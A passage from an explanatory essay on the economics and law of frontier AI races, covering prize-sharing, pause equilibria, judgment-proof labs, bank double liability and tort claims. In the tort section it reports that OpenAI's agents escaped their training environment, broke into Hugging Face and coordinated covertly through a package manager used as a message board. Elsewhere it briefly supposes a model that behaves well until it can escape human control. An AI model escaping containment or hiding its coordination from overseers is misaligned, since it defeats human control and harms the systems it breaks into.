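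A charge may also fail if the prize is large enough. Tan has in mind a race between countries as well as companies, where the winner might gain lasting dominance and consider that worth the charge.

### Labs that trust themselves more than their rivals

So far both competitors have been equally dangerous. But a lab may think that its own system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 2% chance. With a winner-takes-all prize, its reason to lead becomes:

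leader − follower = (1 − own p) × V − I + (rival's p − own p) × D

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. With D at $500 billion, it is worth $5 billion, so the lab would release even if the prize were worth nothing. The size of the catastrophe matters again, but now a larger one gives the lab more reason to release, so the lab that most fears a disaster has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO.

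If the lab is right that it is safer than its rival, and the rival is about to release, going first makes the world safer. But both labs may believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one is wrong, and the rival might have been willing to wait. A lab's belief that it is safer also weakens the effect of the charge. With the full $1 trillion charge, the saviour premium lowers the smallest prize that justifies release from $11.1 billion to $6.06 billion.

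### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. If the follower receives half of the prize, then 1 − 2k is zero and neither competitor gains by leading. Tan calculates that the follower's share needed to match the planner's threshold is:

k = p × D / (I + 2 × p × D)

In the example this is about 45%, and it rises to 49.5% if D is $5 trillion. Tan suggests a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. It would require the winner of the race to share its profits. Nobody would need to prove who caused a catastrophe, and the winner could afford to pay.

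An equal split also discourages the release of safe systems. The leader would pay the cost of release and hand over half the proceeds, so each lab would wait for the other even if there were no danger. Tan accepts too much delay as a safety margin when the alternative might be extinction. The labs would also have to trust the winner to pay, which is hard if winning gives it the power to refuse.

### When the rival would also wait

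The shared loss cancels because Tan compares leading with following at the same moment and the same level of safety. In this comparison, if one lab holds back, its rival immediately releases an equally dangerous system. If the rival would instead wait for a better test, the shared loss would no longer cancel.

Suppose the prize is $10 billion. If both labs wait, the prize shrinks by 20%, the test halves the risk of catastrophe, and each lab has an even chance of leading. If D is a lab's own loss in a catastrophe, the lab expects $8.9 billion − 0.01 × D from releasing now and $3.46 billion − 0.005 × D if both wait. A lab is better off if both wait when D exceeds about $1.1 trillion. But if the rival will release now regardless, a lab gains $8.9 billion by leading rather than following, however large D is.

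Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, analyze this choice as a game between two countries. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c when AGI arrives. Let x be the chance that a country at the normal pace still comes first against an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a restrained rival then brings a country an expected gain of:

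(0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second)

If coming first is worth $10 billion, coming second is worth nothing and x is 0.2, the gain is $3 billion. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c exceeds the gain, mutual restraint is also stable, because neither country wants to break it first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, suggests that risks that accumulate during the race could also create conditions for cooperation.

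Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, when countries can still decide not to race. In both models, the best response to a rival that is already racing is to race. In the RAND game, this is because the shared harm will come anyway. The models differ on whether a country can still be persuaded that its rival will hold back.

Both models also assume that a second reckless competitor adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. That makes sense if the first AGI determines the outcome, but less sense for misuse, where each dangerous model gives criminals another tool. If every release adds its own risk, a lab can make itself safer by holding back even when its rival does not, so it still has reason to weigh part of the shared loss.

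Under the rule in the LessWrong post, a mutual pause is stable when the chance of catastrophe is greater than 1 / (1 + r), where r is how many times worse a catastrophe would be than winning would be good. If it would be 9 times worse, the threshold is 10%, and if it would be 99 times worse, the threshold is 1%. A lab with no rivals would refuse to release at the same threshold, since a rival that has reliably stopped is no longer a threat. According to the post, such a pause would depend mainly on verification, because neither side would want to break it.

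### Seeing what the rival does

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that can each stop development permanently.

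When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, the firms may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may prefer to let the rival stop first.

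*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, tests the shared loss more directly. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them, so the loss is entirely shared.

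If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and developing no faster than safety research allows can both be stable, and the firms may end up in the outcome they both like less. If the danger is high enough, endless racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster progress in safety research also favors restraint. The size of the danger matters a great deal here because the firms can observe and respond to each other's moves.

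Secrecy weakens this restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if that time is short enough, because a longer period of secrecy lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Labs that keep their best models for internal use make restraint harder to sustain.

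Tan agrees that monitoring helps while both competitors are far from AGI, since a leader that knows its rival is years behind can take its time. But a follower that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### Putting numbers on the race

A lab facing competition hurries both because it does not bear all the danger it creates and because it wants to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes in a model of three labs. The labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning a prize worth half of the industry's total value, but a catastrophe caused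 by any lab wipes out all three.

Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the race takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the reward for speed at the level that would lead them to choose that share. At that level, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The model therefore takes the race as given, and Gan uses it to study what would slow the race.

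Gan measures caution by how much a month of delay must reduce the total danger before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all three labs, a lab that delays loses only by getting the money later, which amounts to 0.25% a month. A racing lab also loses 2.5% a month in its chance of winning. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other labs bear the rest, so the reduction it requires is three times its monthly loss, 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or about 8.3%. Charging the lab for all of that danger lowers the required reduction to 2.75%, while removing the contest without charging for the danger lowers it to 0.75%.

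| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab charged for all the danger of its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These results are for one scenario and are not forecasts. The contest's share also depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first achieves about 91% of the reduction that a common rule would bring, but removing it when the labs are already charged for the danger achieves only 39%. The average of the two is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average falls to 44% and the uncharged danger becomes the larger cause. If that chance is below about 12%, no reward for speed can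 make the labs in the model race as fast as Gan assumes.

The 33% probably also understates the effect of a full charge. The labs in Gan's model pay only for damage to the three companies' own value, which is also what the common rule maximizes. A charge that included the public's losses would be much larger and would slow the labs further.

Gan's results support Tan's case for sharing the prize. Halving the prize, from 50% to 25% of the industry's value, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Spending more on safety helps less than it otherwise would, because labs respond by racing faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan therefore expects voluntary safety audits, such as those in September's White House accord, to reduce the danger without slowing the labs.

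If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. A country that charged only its own labs might have the same problem with foreign competitors. If labs published all their capability findings immediately, everyone would also slow down, since nobody could get ahead. But Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals could use the findings too.

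### How people behave when a rival takes risks

These models assume that labs calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units.

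Players also risked a setback that could wipe out everything they had earned. The risk grew with the proportion of a player's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback never harmed the rival, so this was an assigned loss.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. The size of the risk did have some effect, since unsafe choices were somewhat more common in a group added later with a maximum risk of 10%. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

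The other player's behavior mattered more. In the simpler analyses, participants had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafe development in the round after their rival made an unsafe move. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both had played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a participant was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance and do not claim that they show cause and effect.

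The experiment used small stakes and online volunteers rather than lab executives. It still raises a doubt about assigned losses, because increasing an already large risk did not make players more careful. This may be because a player could never lose more than the game had paid out, just as a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

### What a rival does to the decision to wait

In the running example, a lab with a cost share of 0.5 and no rivals waits for the new test because waiting is worth $5.42 billion and releasing now is worth $4.90 billion.

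Now let x be the chance that a rival takes the whole market while the lab waits, and let C be any further cost of coming second. Waiting is then worth:

(1 − x) × value of waiting without a rival − x × C

If C is zero, a lab with a cost share of 0.5 releases now when x is more than about 10%. Waiting was better for the lab by only $0.52 billion, so a modest threat is enough to make it release now.

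This calculation treats the lab's half of the loss as assigned, so the lab owes nothing if it loses the race and the rival's model causes a catastrophe. If the loss is shared, the lab suffers its half whichever model causes the catastrophe. Losing the race to a rival whose model carries the same 1% risk then also exposes the lab to $5 billion of expected harm, and it releases now if the chance of losing is more than about 5%.

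The contrast is larger when the cost share is 1. A lab that bears a fully assigned loss expects to lose $0.1 billion by releasing now, so it waits even if it is certain to be beaten and earn nothing. A lab that would suffer an equally large shared loss releases once the chance of being beaten exceeds about 23%. Even developers who valued everyone's lives as much as their own could therefore release early if they thought a rival was about to do the same.

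A fully charged lab can still be pushed into releasing if coming second costs more than the lost profit. With a 20% chance of being beaten, it releases only if C is more than about $12 billion:

0.8 × $2.92 billion − 0.2 × C < −$0.1 billion

That is a lot compared with the profit from one model, but not compared with the value of a leading lab. Losing 1% of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought would cost its owners $20 billion. A charge on every competitor would reduce this pressure, because rivals would also have a reason to wait and the chance of being beaten would fall.

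## Why a company's losses stop at its assets

A $1 trillion charge for causing a catastrophe gives a lab the full incentive to delay release only if the lab has $1 trillion to lose. A poorer lab can lose only what it has, so the rest of the charge doesn't affect its decision. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes.

### The judgment-proof problem

Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, modeled people who might cause accidents they could not afford to pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the problem its usual name and added insurance to the model. In Shavell's simplest example, a person with $30,000 causes $100,000 of harm. That person loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, and so has no reason to fear the larger accident more than the smaller one. Likewise, a company can lose no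 more than its assets, so an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

In the running example, a lab with $100 billion in assets can lose at most a tenth of the $1 trillion that a catastrophe would cost, so its cost share is 0.1. Releasing now is worth $8.90 billion to the lab and waiting for the test is worth $7.42 billion, so it releases now.

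| What the lab can lose | Cost share | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.02 | $9.70 billion | $7.82 billion | Release |
| $100 billion | 0.1 | $8.90 billion | $7.42 billion | Release |
| $200 billion | 0.2 | $7.90 billion | $6.92 billion | Release |
| $400 billion | 0.4 | $5.90 billion | $5.92 billion | Wait |
| $1 trillion | 1 | −$0.10 billion | $2.92 billion | Wait |

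The lab's decision changes at about $396 billion. If the catastrophe cost $100 trillion, the cost shares would be a hundred times smaller. The values in the table and the lab's choices would stay the same, because a lab reacts to the size of a disaster only up to the point where the disaster bankrupts it.

The lab with $100 billion still has some reason for caution. It would wait if the delay cost it less than about 5% of its profit, or two and a half weeks of sales. It would also accept the full ten-week delay if it estimated the chance of catastrophe at close to 4% instead of 1%.

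### Less care and more risk

Shavell separates two mistakes that a judgment-proof company makes. Let x be what it spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, L the loss and A the company's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that makes x + p(x) × L as small as possible. A company that must pay for every accident it causes, and does not mind risk for its own sake, instead minimizes:

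x + p(x) × A

Because A is smaller than L, the company spends too little on care, and if A is small enough it spends nothing. It may also take on an activity that it should avoid altogether, because it goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x) × A, even if the expected harm to others is far greater. A lab can make both mistakes, by testing a model too little and by releasing one that it ought to shelve. The lab with $100 billion would never choose to shelve its model, because it expects to lose $1 billion by releasing it and to earn $9.9 billion.

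A limit on what a company can lose also changes the kind of care it takes. *Disappearing defendants versus judgment-proof injurers* (2008) shows that such a limit affects incentives differently from a proportional cut in liability. Suppose a lab could install an emergency shutdown system that would reduce a $1 trillion catastrophe to $200 billion. If the lab had to pay a tenth of any loss, the system would reduce its payment from $100 billion to $20 billion. If it were liable for the full loss but had only $100 billion, the system would save it nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Such a lab gains from making a catastrophe less likely, but not from making one smaller, unless the harm falls below what it can pay.

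Being judgment-proof also slightly encourages a company to spend on safety, because its victims would take that money anyway if it went bankrupt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this matters little when accidents are rare. In the running example, the lab would have lost the money in only one case out of a hundred, so its discount on safety is about 1%.

The effect of limited assets also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Summers and Shavell both found that a lack of assets reduces the incentive to take care by less under negligence. If a court treated waiting for the test as reasonable care, a lab would owe nothing if it waited and would risk everything it had if it didn't. It would then wait if it had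 about $198 billion to lose, instead of $396 billion.

That advantage depends on how courts treat causation. If they held a careless lab liable only for catastrophes that the test would have caught, the threshold would return to $396 billion. The 2008 paper finds that a negligence rule of this kind can leave society worse off than strict liability. Under negligence, a lab that takes reasonable care also isn't liable for the risk that remains, so it could still release models too dangerous to be worth releasing.

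### Which AI companies could pay

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked which developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The figures below are from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

| Company | Finances | Trout's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions | Could pay |
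| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, backed by Elon Musk | Much better placed than other start-ups |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear, because it would depend on investors |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, not yet profitable | Probably bankrupt, unless it could raise more money |
| Mistral, Cohere | Yearly revenue of about $30 million and $100 million | Probably bankrupt |

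Anthropic's finances have changed greatly since then. By thezvi's estimate, it had $131 billion by October 2026, enough to pay the $20 billion six times over. Trout expected the start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

But $20 billion measures what insurers can cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic's $131 billion would barely cover the hurricane damage and would cover less than 1% of the pandemic's cost. In the running example, $131 billion gives a cost share of 0.13, and the lab still releases now.

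However, a company's owners can lose more than its cash, because a catastrophe could also wipe out the value of its shares, such as the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought. Most of that value would disappear rather than go to the victims, so a lab can have a strong reason to be careful even when it could not compensate them. By this measure, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each worth trillions, also have more than $396 billion at stake.

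But delay can reduce the same share value. For a lab that would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, waiting is worth $3.02 billion more than releasing now, or about 0.15% of $2 trillion. If investors took the delay as a sign that the lab was falling behind, and its shares fell by more than that, its owners would be better off with immediate release.

Trout concludes that competition, overconfidence and the difficulty of profiting from safety research do more than judgment-proofness to make AI companies take too little care. This surprised Trout, who had argued the opposite in earlier work. As one argument, Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and guesses that they would not. The company in the running example would not change its behavior either, because $80 billion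 is far below the sum at which waiting becomes the more profitable choice.

### Ways to put more assets within reach

A rich company can make itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary that owns very little. If the subsidiary causes a disaster, its victims can normally claim only what the subsidiary has. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell argues that extending liability this way reduces risk if the parent has assets of its own and can control what the subsidiary does.

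Lawmakers could also require a minimum level of assets before a company may release a model, but this would exclude companies that could easily pay for the expected harm they create. Shavell's example is a chemical plant whose accidents could cost millions of dollars but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay the $100,000 ought to be able to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut many of them out. A lab in the running example creates $10 billion of expected harm, which several labs could pay, but hardly any company could meet a $1 trillion asset requirement. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance can shut out poorer companies too. Friedman would instead make the other labs pay whatever the responsible one could not.

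### When a company is close to failing

Suppose a lab has $8 billion and owes $10 billion at the end of the year. If it releases its model now, it earns $10 billion in time to repay the loan, and its owners keep $8 billion. If it waits for a safety test, the money arrives too late, the lenders take over the company, and the owners get nothing. The owners would also get nothing after a catastrophe. Release is therefore worth nearly $8 billion to them if catastrophe is unlikely, while waiting is worth nothing. They would prefer release even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%.

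The lenders might extend the loan if they understood the danger, since they would lose their money in a catastrophe too. Even so, the owners of a company near failure have already lost their own stake, so if they take a gamble, any further losses fall on other people.

Fear of bankruptcy can also make a company careful. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company's owners want it to survive because they would lose its future profits as well as its assets if it failed. If a lawsuit is the most likely cause of failure, the company may take more care than a rich one would. If poor sales are the most likely cause, the company cuts safety spending to stay in business and takes less care than Shavell's model predicts.

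Trout thinks most AI start-ups are in the second position, because they worry more about falling behind rivals and losing their investors than about a rare disaster. Such companies also have bills that come due whether or not safety tests are finished, such as Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX for computing capacity.

Studies of other industries fit this account. Trout reports that companies with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work. However, a shortage of cash could cause this without any deliberate gamble.

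### Expecting the government to step in

A company that expects a rescue stands to lose less than its full assets. If the lab with $100 billion thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will pay its bill, it expects to lose $50 billion in a catastrophe. Its cost share falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and it would need about $792 billion in assets, instead of $396 billion, to prefer waiting.

Companies may buy too little insurance against disaster if they expect the government to rescue them, which economists call charity hazard. Governments find it hard to promise they will let a vital industry collapse, and banks benefited from this in 2008. Trout argues that AI companies could expect similar treatment if a disaster were large enough to force the government to act, and if officials believed the economy or national security depended on the industry. Trout thinks the risks experts describe already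 meet the first condition, and that the second looks increasingly likely.

A government can help a company in less obvious ways than a bailout. It might send emergency teams to contain the damage, compensate the victims itself, or give the company cheap loans and contracts to speed its recovery. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the companies responsible seem to have received little lasting help, though they did rely on government emergency services and funds.

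How much a rescue weakens caution depends on whom it protects. If the government keeps a lab's models running but takes the company away from its shareholders, the shareholders lose as much as they would in a bankruptcy. The public might also demand punishment rather than a rescue. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators that damaged its profits and slowed its growth. The more labs expect such a backlash, the less reason they have to count on a rescue.

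### Shareholders, executives and staff

Under limited liability, the people who make a lab's decisions can lose the value of any shares they own in it, but as shareholders they owe nothing more, however much harm the lab does. Trout's judgment of xAI relies partly on Musk's fortune of about $374 billion. Musk could choose to pay xAI's victims from that fortune, but as a shareholder he would not normally have to.

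Executives and staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares or options. Shares can rise without limit if the company succeeds but cannot fall below zero. Options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, are more one-sided. Suppose an executive of the lab in the running example has new options on 1% of the company that pay out only if its value rises above today's level. They are worth $99 million on average if the lab releases now and $79 million if it waits. A catastrophe would make them worthless, but the executive would lose only the expected gain. The executive's cost share is therefore zero, and no test is good enough to make waiting worthwhile for the executive.

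Options that have already gained a lot of value encourage caution, because their holder could lose that gain. An early employee with $50 million in shares therefore has more reason to be careful than a new one, at least until the early employee sells the shares.

Executives are also protected because they may have sold their shares and left before the consequences of a release appear. Trout quotes John Downer, who has written about catastrophic technologies, on the problem of managers who stay only a few years and answer to investors every quarter.

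### What happened when bankers had more to lose

The closest evidence on whether personal liability changes risk-taking comes from American banks. Before the Great Depression, many states imposed double liability on bank shareholders. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe its creditors an amount equal to the face value of their shares.

*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared banks in states with double liability laws to banks whose owners had ordinary limited liability. The results suggest that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble at once. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) also found that banks took fewer risks when their owners had to help cover losses.

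*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021) compares about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Depression. Banks with limited liability had a distress rate 29% higher than banks whose owners had more to lose. For example, if 10 in every 100 of the more exposed banks ran into trouble, about 13 in every 100 limited-liability banks did. The difference remained after adjusting for local conditions, which were measured using national banks because they followed the same rules in every state.

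In 1928 the banks whose owners were more exposed to losses had no less debt relative to their capital and no more cash than the other banks, so they did not look safer on paper. They may have made better loans, or gambled less after their first losses, when the owners of a failing company are tempted to take more risk.

These comparisons all concern owners, but Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied managers, using changes in marriage law in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected part of a newly married couple's property from the husband's creditors, so a banker who married after the change had less to lose than one who married before. Banks run by managers who married after the change borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

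The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability fell most, which suggests that liability was the cause and not some other difference, such as age. The bankers with more to lose were also quicker to recognize bad news. This bears on AI safety because a lab's managers may be the first to know that something is wrong.

The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* discusses bringing such rules back for modern banks to reduce risk without further restricting what banks may do. For AI companies, double liability would help but might not be enough. If the owners of the lab with $100 billion had to find another $100 billion after a catastrophe, releasing now would be worth $7.90 billion and waiting $6.92 billion, so they would still release. For waiting to be worth more, they would need to risk roughly four times the company's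 assets. Lawmakers would also have to base the charge on something other than face value, which for many modern shares is a fraction of a cent.

### Pay that executives can lose

Another way to expose managers to losses is to hold back part of their pay and cancel it if things go wrong. From 2015, for example, British regulators required banks to be able to recover bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. In *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann instead proposed tying executives' pay to the value of a bank's bonds as well as its shares, so that executives would also lose when the bank's lenders did.

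A lab could apply the idea by holding its executives' shares for ten years and canceling them if one of its models caused a catastrophe. In the running example, an executive who would earn a $10 million bonus from immediate release, and $8 million after a delay, would need almost $400 million at stake to prefer waiting. The stake has to be that large because waiting lowers the chance of losing it by only half a percentage point.

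Canceling an executive's pay if they skipped the test would work with much less money at stake. If the executive had a 50% chance of getting caught, about $4 million would be enough. But this works only if someone can say in advance which tests a lab must run and can find out whether it ran them.

Executives could escape either arrangement by hedging, for example by buying a contract that pays out if the company's shares collapse. A lab can forbid this, but it would have to monitor the executives' private investments, and perhaps those of their families.

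Departures cause a further problem. If people lose their held-back pay when they leave, a rival can hire them by replacing it with money that has no such condition. If they remain entitled to it after leaving, their successors' decisions can cause them to lose it. Companies in California cannot prevent these moves with non-compete agreements because state law does not enforce them. Trout recalls that when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

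If only one lab adopted strict rules, it would also find it harder to recruit, since its competitors could offer the same pay without the risk. A law covering every lab in a country would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not foreign ones. People who expect AI to transform or destroy the economy within a few years may also care little about money they would receive in ten years.

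Shavell points out that the threat of prison may deter someone who has too few assets to fear a lawsuit, but that imprisonment is costly for society. It would also be hard to decide which of the many people involved in a release deserved prison.

### From failed banks to catastrophes

The banking studies describe losses that people survived, so officials could add up a failed bank's debts, demand money from its shareholders and sue those who refused to pay. Failures were also common enough that bankers had seen what happened to colleagues. No AI lab has yet caused a catastrophe, and Trout reports that companies manage rare disasters better in older industries that have already experienced them.

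An extra $100 per share could cover a meaningful part of a failed bank's debts, but the same rule applied to a lab might cover a tenth of a $1 trillion loss or a thousandth of a $100 trillion one. The 29% difference between banks therefore gives little idea of how much double liability would change a lab's decisions.

The evidence is most relevant to disasters that a lab could largely pay for, such as a cyberattack with damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. Precautions against these disasters might also give some protection against larger ones. For example, a lab that guards its models against theft to avoid a $50 billion lawsuit also makes it harder for terrorists to steal one. Trout makes a similar argument about extinction, which no insurer could cover, but it depends on how much large and small disasters share causes. A model that behaves well until it can escape human control might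 not cause any smaller accidents first.

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect the money. Double liability and canceled pay would add nothing to the shared loss that owners and executives already face, and so would give a lab no extra reason to delay release.

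## Damages after the harm

A lab can lose no more in court than its assets, and it may lose far less if its victims cannot win. Tort law lets people sue whoever injured them or damaged their property. In the United States, each state has its own tort law, which judges have mostly developed case by case. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

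### What a victim has to prove

Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports on a panel for congressional staff that covered the elements of a negligence claim. The victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable precautions, that the victim suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury.

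Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish when people are injured. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this already exposes developers to considerable liability. But the duty covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan notes that if a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone.

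Breach is harder to prove because the victim normally has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In the law review article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in 2027), Weil points out that courts do not count a decision not to build or release a system as such a precaution. A lab might therefore be liable for skipping a test that its competitors run, but probably not for releasing a model a year before a better test existed.

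Courts also look at what the rest of an industry does. A lab that doesn't wait for interpretability tests looks normal if no other lab waits, but it would be easier to sue if most of the leading labs began to. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that victims face a high bar while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

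To prove causation, a victim must show that a choice made inside the lab led to the model's behavior, and that the behavior led to the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If an engineered virus started a pandemic, investigators might have to work out which of several models had helped the attacker, and whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

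### When a criminal gives the order, and when nobody does

If a criminal uses a model to cause harm, the developer can argue that the criminal is to blame. Courts generally agree when the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. Labs have publicly warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they would struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen these. But van der Merwe and colleagues add that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, reasoning that such lawsuits would be bad for society. AI developers could likewise be liable in one state and not in another.

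If a model causes harm that nobody wanted, there may be no human wrongdoer. The main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to attribute to anyone when an AI agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

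A California law, AB 316, bars AI developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, and JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the law does not create strict liability. A company can still defend itself by showing that it tested its model and installed reasonable safeguards.

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a case in which researchers tested a model by having it write a computer worm, and the worm escaped the test environment and damaged computers around the world. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. According to the account Keith reports, the agents had coordinated by using a software package manager as a message board. A negligence case would depend on whether OpenAI had isolated the training environment well enough, watched the agents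 closely enough and reacted fast enough. A lab can improve all three without delaying a release.

Ramakrishnan suggests making breach easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, a jury could infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data.

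Product liability is another route, since it lets a victim challenge the model itself rather than the developer's conduct. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a federal court allowed such a claim over a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan points out that, either way, product liability would not cover harm from internal use or from a stolen model.

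Even where someone can sue, a developer may have arranged for another company to pay. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider's new terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract cannot stop an injured person who never signed it from suing the provider, but it may let the provider recover the damages from a customer who had no way to test the model.

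### How the rule affects the decision to release

Under strict liability a victim does not have to prove breach, so the rule affects whether a lab releases a model at all, as well as how carefully it does so. The table shows what each choice is worth to the lab in the running example, in billions of dollars, assuming the lab could pay the whole $1 trillion. It covers a future test that catches half of dangerous models and one that catches only a tenth.

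| Rule | Release now | Wait for the 50% test | Wait for the 10% test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
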